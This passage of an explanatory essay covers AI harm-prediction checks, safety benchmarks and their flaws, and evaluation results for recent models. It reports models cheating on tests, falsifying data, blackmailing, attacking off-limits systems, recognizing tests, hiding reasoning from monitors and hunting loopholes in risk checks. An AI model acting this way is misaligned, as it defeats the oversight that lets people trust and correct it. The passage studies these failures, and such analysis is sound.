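The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. This is sensible because some harm may happen anyway. A very ill patient may die whatever the adviser says, and a simple threshold would then block even good medical advice. But comparing odds can lead the system to block a tiny increase in risk and allow a large one. Suppose it blocks anything that more than triples the odds. Raising the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in 100 million multiplies the odds by ten, so the system blocks it. Raising the probability from 40% to 60% multiplies them by only 2.25, so the system allows it. Developers would have to choose the threshold with both kinds of case in mind.

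Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the disasters they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in training favours those few. Counting possibilities is more convincing here than in the usual arguments for doom, because the designers deliberately remove the pressure that could favour dangerous predictors.

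The proof addresses deception by the predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing a working predictor. It also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard, so an honest predictor could still approve sodium bromide if nothing in its data suggested the compound was poisonous. The researchers specify what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but don't provide it.

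### A cautious bound on harm

In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a system can limit harm when it doesn't know which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could approve a fatal action if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the most alarming prediction, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may reject nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues look for a compromise by ignoring theories that the evidence makes very implausible.

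Suppose the adviser has three theories about what happens when someone pours a particular cleaner down a drain:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals don't react | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| They react slowly | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| They react violently | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.062. With a threshold of 0.08, a check that used the average would allow the cleaner.

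The cautious check ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest chance of harm among the kept theories as its estimate. With α = 0.1, it keeps the first two theories, estimates the chance of harm at 0.10 and blocks the cleaner. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and estimates the chance at 0.60.

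The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept

as long as α is smaller than δ times the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. The system must therefore have considered the true theory from the start, and it has to calculate the probabilities of its theories correctly. Someone must also supply information about which outcomes are harmful. There is a simpler bound for data that are independent draws from an unchanging process, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data it needs, and an agent's own actions usually change the data it sees.

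One test of the idea used a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too large. The program preferred high payouts, so its goal conflicted with safety. It started with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the machine. With that many, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. When α was very small, the check rejected almost every action, so the program rarely blew up the machine but earned little. When α was close to 1, the check rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the check performed about as well as one that used the average.

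A loose threshold was unsafe even when a check in the experiment used the true theory. That check allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. A program that took that much risk on all 25 turns would have a 93% chance of at least one explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵). The threshold for a single action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk that people will accept.

### What happened when agents used forecasts

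Some developers already use language models to forecast harm before an agent acts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models on computer tasks and simulated household tasks. In the strictest setting, a forecast of harm blocked the action, and the agent had to revise it and submit it again. This is what changed compared with having no forecasts:

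| Model | Computer tasks: safety score | Computer tasks: completion score | Household tasks: confirmed safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved safety on the computer tasks for all four models, though three completed less of the work. On the household tasks, only Gemini completed clearly more tasks safely. When agents could see a forecast but were free to ignore it, two of the four scored lower on safety in the computer tasks than they did without forecasts.

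The forecasts were often poor, especially for later steps. A model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many dangerous actions, because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but detects none of the dangerous ones.

Better forecasts might not be enough, however. Zhao and colleagues found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the forecasts. Perhaps making an agent stop and reconsider helps even if the warning is wrong. Agents also broke safety rules after receiving forecasts that the researchers had verified for individual actions, so having that knowledge didn't reliably lead to safe conduct.

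The results show that attaching a forecaster to an agent is much harder than adding one subtraction to Karnofsky's program. They aren't a test of Scientist AI, because these were ordinary language models.

### Actions selected to pass the check

A check that is accurate on ordinary actions can be much less accurate on the ones that reach users. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful plans, and an adviser keeps submitting new versions of the same harmful plan because it scores highest for usefulness. If the check's errors are independent, at least one version gets through 14% of the time after three attempts and 92% after 50. In practice the errors won't be independent. If the check has a blind spot, the first version may get through, and if it reliably detects what is wrong with the plan, rewording may never help. Retrying selects for whatever mistakes the check does make, just as a strong search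 selects for errors in a usefulness score.

Safe RLHF offers slight evidence of this. Its cost model correctly classified 96% of replies as safe or unsafe in the first round of training, but only about 85% in the next two. By then, researchers had added prompts from deliberate attacks, and the replies came from models that earlier rounds had already trained towards giving answers that pass as safe. Either change could have made the replies harder to classify.

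In 2024, Bengio and his colleagues listed a related open problem, which was how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about what does harm and a theory about what people record as harm fit the data equally well. If the agent hides an injury, the second theory will start to fit better. The cautious check could prevent the first such case, because it would still be using both theories, but only if it counts tampering as harm.

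Developers can reduce these problems by limiting how often an adviser may retry, sending repeated failures to a person, and keeping the final check out of the adviser's training. However, an adviser not trained on the check will keep making proposals that the check blocks.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Someone also has to tell the system which harms to estimate. Dai and colleagues gave their workers 14 categories of harm, but the workers still disagreed about a third of the time on which reply was safer. OpenAI wrote a policy for each kind of sensitive request. In the drain example, the harm estimate might cover burns and poisonous fumes but leave out damage to the pipes or the river downstream.

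A system that understands language can help with this. Bengio's group suggests that it should consider several interpretations of a safety rule and be careful when any plausible one suggests harm. That would protect people from a system that fixes on one wrong reading, but it wouldn't settle whether a 1% risk of a burn is acceptable to unclog a drain.

### Who pays for a strict limit

Lowering the limit in the drain example from 0.02 to 0.005 would change the recommendation from the snake to the plunger and reduce usefulness by 20 points. Whether a company accepts such a reduction depends partly on what its competitors do.

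Safety training can also make a model more useful. When Bai and colleagues trained their larger models to be helpful and harmless, the models also did better on many standard tests, although the smallest models got worse. Safe-completion training made OpenAI's model more helpful without making it less safe. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to adopt improvements like these, but less reason to block actions on the basis of forecasts. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, such blocking multiplied the amount of text the models processed by about six on computer tasks and three on household tasks, and the agents often finished less of the work.

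Customers may gladly pay for a check that protects them. They have less reason to pay for one that protects strangers. Suppose two companies sell similar advisers and each can use a strict limit or a loose one. With invented profits, in millions of dollars, the choices might look like this:

| | Other company is strict | Other company is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Your company is strict | 50 | 35 |
| Your company is loose | 60 | 42 |

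Each company earns more with a loose limit whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn 42. Each would have earned 50 if both had chosen the strict limit, because accidents damage the whole industry's reputation. A company can therefore know exactly how to build a safer adviser, and prefer that every company build one, and still not do it. If companies with a loose limit had to pay more than 10 million dollars for the harm they do to others, both would choose the strict one.

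## What tests of AI models show about capability and safety

The trend claim is that models become safer simply by becoming more capable. If that were true, companies would have less reason to resist strict limits. Researchers can test the claim by ranking many models by capability and checking whether the more capable ones also do better on safety tests.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for 26 chat models:

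1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions.
2. They combined these into a single capability score, a weighted sum with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores.
3. They ran the models on safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer.
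4. They ranked the models by capability and again by safety, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

Their measure of agreement, the Spearman correlation, is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ n(n² − 1)

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can be high even if the safest model is barely safer than the least safe one.

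Ren and colleagues compared their results with the correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
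| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

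Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed capability. The paper's title refers to the danger that a developer could train a bigger model that scores higher on these tests and present the gain as progress on safety.

The ETHICS result supports the knowledge claim, because more capable models were better at recognizing what is wrong. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models do, and more capable models did worse on both. Training on people's approval can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because the correlation was almost the same (−0.66) in base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

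Ren and colleagues themselves suggest this distinction between moral knowledge and behaviour, but they warn against using it to predict the results of other tests. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while another had −0.37.

The WMDP result is less surprising, since a model that knows more biology will also know more about its dangerous uses. But an adviser needs some of that knowledge to warn people about hazards, so a model with none of the hazardous knowledge WMDP tests for might be worse at recognizing dangerous suggestions.

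Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation with capability scores as a weakness in a safety test, because the test adds little to what capability tests already measure. But they also accept that if such a test does measure something people want, more capable models will probably provide it. On this reading, safety researchers can focus on sycophancy, because misconceptions should become less common as models improve.

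### When the score measures something else

The scoring method can determine whether safety appears to improve with capability. For example, a harm estimate is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that when the system predicts a 10% chance of harm, harm happens about 10% of the time. In the study by Ren and colleagues, a direct measure of calibration on general-knowledge questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96.

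The difference arises because the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty that remains

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. This lower score is better, because the overconfident model gets more answers right.

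In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. Tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. If safety tests disagree, no single correlation can show whether "safety" rises with capability.

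Some tests also make weak models look safe. AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful tasks with several steps, and the less of each task the agent completes, the better its safety score. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails therefore counts as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable, got the best safety score.

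R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, has a different fault. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe catches every dangerous record and is right 52.7% of the time, so on the test's main score, called F1, it gets

2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beat five of the 21 models in the study, though an adviser that called everything dangerous would be no use to anyone.

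### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with how agents behaved in three other settings. They measured capability by combining two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They began with about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, then extended the two safety comparisons to about 40.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, about 20 models | About 40 models |
|---|---|---|
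| Completes retail customer-service tasks | 0.60 | not repeated |
| Avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Gives safe answers to forbidden requests in jailbreak prompts | 0.08 | 0.34 |

In the first group, more capable models completed more of the work but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and safety improved on both measures when the researchers added more models, though chance could explain either change. They had already seen how a small group can mislead, when an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared once they had 18.

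A model's developer also seemed to matter. Models with similar exam scores behaved differently depending on who made them, and within individual companies the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Developers train their models differently, so we would expect these results if training influences conduct more than capability does. The study can't prove this, because it had only a few models from each company and the exams don't test how well a model can act.

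*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's safety score and its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies.

Even a real correlation may have little to do with capability itself. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 leading models in 10 languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, higher scores on a general knowledge exam went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03, so a model that did unusually well on the exam in one language was no harder to attack in that language. Subtracting the averages also removes the differences between models, so this result doesn't refute the trend claim. It does show that some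 models and languages can do better on both measures without one causing the other.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The best recent evidence for the trend claim comes from *system cards*, documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
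|---|---|---|
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, such as an unauthorized payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Seriously misbehaved on past coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed the first three tests to provoke bad behaviour, so they produce much higher rates of it than ordinary use does. It built the second test after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers.

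For the last test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier part of each conversation and had both models produce the next turn, while another model simulated the responses of any tools they used. A monitor then graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

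Astra received 34 flags at this level, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the tasks are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

The more capable model therefore behaved better on most of OpenAI's measures. But OpenAI had also changed many parts of training to improve alignment, from the model's initial training text to the way answers were scored. The comparison can't separate the effect of those changes from that of greater capability, just as Waymo's record can't show what good driving would achieve without safety work.

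The three GPT-5.6 models make a slightly better comparison because they belong to the same generation. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Luna scored 55.7, Terra 57.7 and Sol 60.5. Their rates of unwanted outcomes in office work were 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8%, respectively. Sol, the best on the medical test, was hardly safer at office work than Luna, the worst, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

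HealthBench Professional is one of the few tests in the card that concern advice. Astra scored 64.7, compared with 60.5 for Sol and 51.8 for the older GPT-5.5. That is good news for people who ask AI systems about their diet, but the score combines usefulness with safety, so it could rise because the model explains things more completely, even if it still occasionally suggests something poisonous.

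### AI systems that do the safety work

One study changed the training while keeping capability roughly constant. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI systems to propose training methods and data to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and weakness against jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a test the AI systems had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from ideas supplied by human researchers didn't improve the results.

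This is strong evidence that developers can make a model safer without making it more capable, so safety doesn't simply follow from capability. But the study also suggests another way the trend claim could come true. If more capable AI systems are better at finding and fixing safety problems, progress in capability could make safety easier to achieve, as long as developers use those systems for that work.

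These automated researchers worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. They tried to raise scores on safety tests, which are proxies for safety. The extra checks make it less likely that the methods only exploited faults in particular tests, but they provide less reassurance about harms that nobody has written a test for, such as bad strategic advice whose consequences take ten years to appear.

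### Cheating on the tests

Tests of capability can go wrong too, because a model may cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

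METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating:

- as failure: 11.3 hours
- left out of the data: 71 hours
- as success: more than 270 hours

METR considered none of these figures robust. The second figure had a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Cheating on tests makes it harder to study how safety changes as capability grows, because it affects the measurement of both. If evaluators count cheating as success, the models that cheat most also look the most capable, and bad behaviour will seem to increase with capability. Counting it as failure may make those models look less capable than they are.

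*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes security tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules or going outside the permitted area. Every model AISI checked cheated in some of the tests, but the rate of cheating showed no clear trend as capability rose. AISI thinks the details of each model's training have a large influence on cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, so users can't rely on a model to report its own misconduct.

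In September 2026 AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's tests, in which Astra was much better than Sol at respecting boundaries. But the two sets of tests put the models in different situations. Exceeding the scope in AISI's simulations probably took skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model might have stayed within scope only because it couldn't work out how to exceed it.

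Astra also misbehaved far less often when its instructions explicitly forbade the harmful action. In results from AISI that OpenAI published with its system card, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out. The 12% matters more for judging whether an adviser is safe, because a safe adviser also has to avoid harms that nobody thought to forbid.

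AISI's findings are evidence against the idea that each new model will be safe enough by default. They also show that outside testing is useful, because Astra attacked off-limits targets in AISI's simulations but never did in OpenAI's own test with very hard security tasks.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well because it recognizes signs of a test. In the coding comparison, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned one, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out cases where a model recognized a possible test without writing it down.

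Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

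In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. This suspicion could make Astra look worse than it is, because it might attack only targets that it correctly identifies as fake. However, AISI notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then acted outside their limits.

Developers also rely on reading a model's reasoning, which is harder with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and better at controlling what it wrote. The monitor in the coding comparison judged misbehaviour from this written reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misconduct was harder to see. This is less of a concern for the office tests, which measured outcomes such as unauthorized payments and still showed a large improvement.

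METR had anticipated this problem in June. It described Sol's obvious misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and so would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's results fit this worry, but a model that really had improved would also receive fewer flags. Distinguishing improvement from evasion requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning.

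### Fewer failures, larger failures

Even if Astra's lower rates are entirely real, it may not be less dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better aligned than Sol but is also OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic similarly described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest.

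Total harm depends on three numbers:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of incidents × average harm per incident

OpenAI's coding comparison provides the rates. The table combines them with invented figures for the other two numbers.

| | Tasks | Serious incidents | Harm per incident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 million | 1,346 | $1,000 | $1.3 million |
| Astra, same harm per incident | 1 million | 627 | $1,000 | $0.6 million |
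| Astra, triple the harm per incident | 1 million | 627 | $3,000 | $1.9 million |
| Astra, triple the harm and double the tasks | 2 million | 1,254 | $3,000 | $3.8 million |

For the same number of tasks, Astra does less harm overall as long as its average incident is less than about 2.1 times as harmful as Sol's (73/34). Nobody has measured how their harm per incident compares, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence about capability. On a set of long simulated cyber operations, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%, a ratio of about 2.2. If harm per incident rose in the same proportion, it would almost exactly cancel the fall in the incident rate. This is only an illustration, because most of the coding incidents involved carelessness or overeagerness to finish a task, and a model can delete the wrong file without being good at hacking.

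The last row matters because people give more useful models more work. A model that gives excellent answers will attract more users, who will ask it about more important decisions and check its answers less. Its average harmful suggestion could therefore do more damage even if the model hadn't changed.

A low rate can also obscure serious incidents. AISI disclosed a case in which agents in a routine security test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases of such behaviour across 10 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most runs went as intended, but AISI still had to stop all the related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models.

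Rare, severe harm is the hardest kind to rule out by testing. Level 4 on OpenAI's scale means that a harmful action was part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor flagged neither Astra nor Sol at that level in the 54,218 coding tasks. Even if the monitor would have caught every case, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, at 95% confidence.
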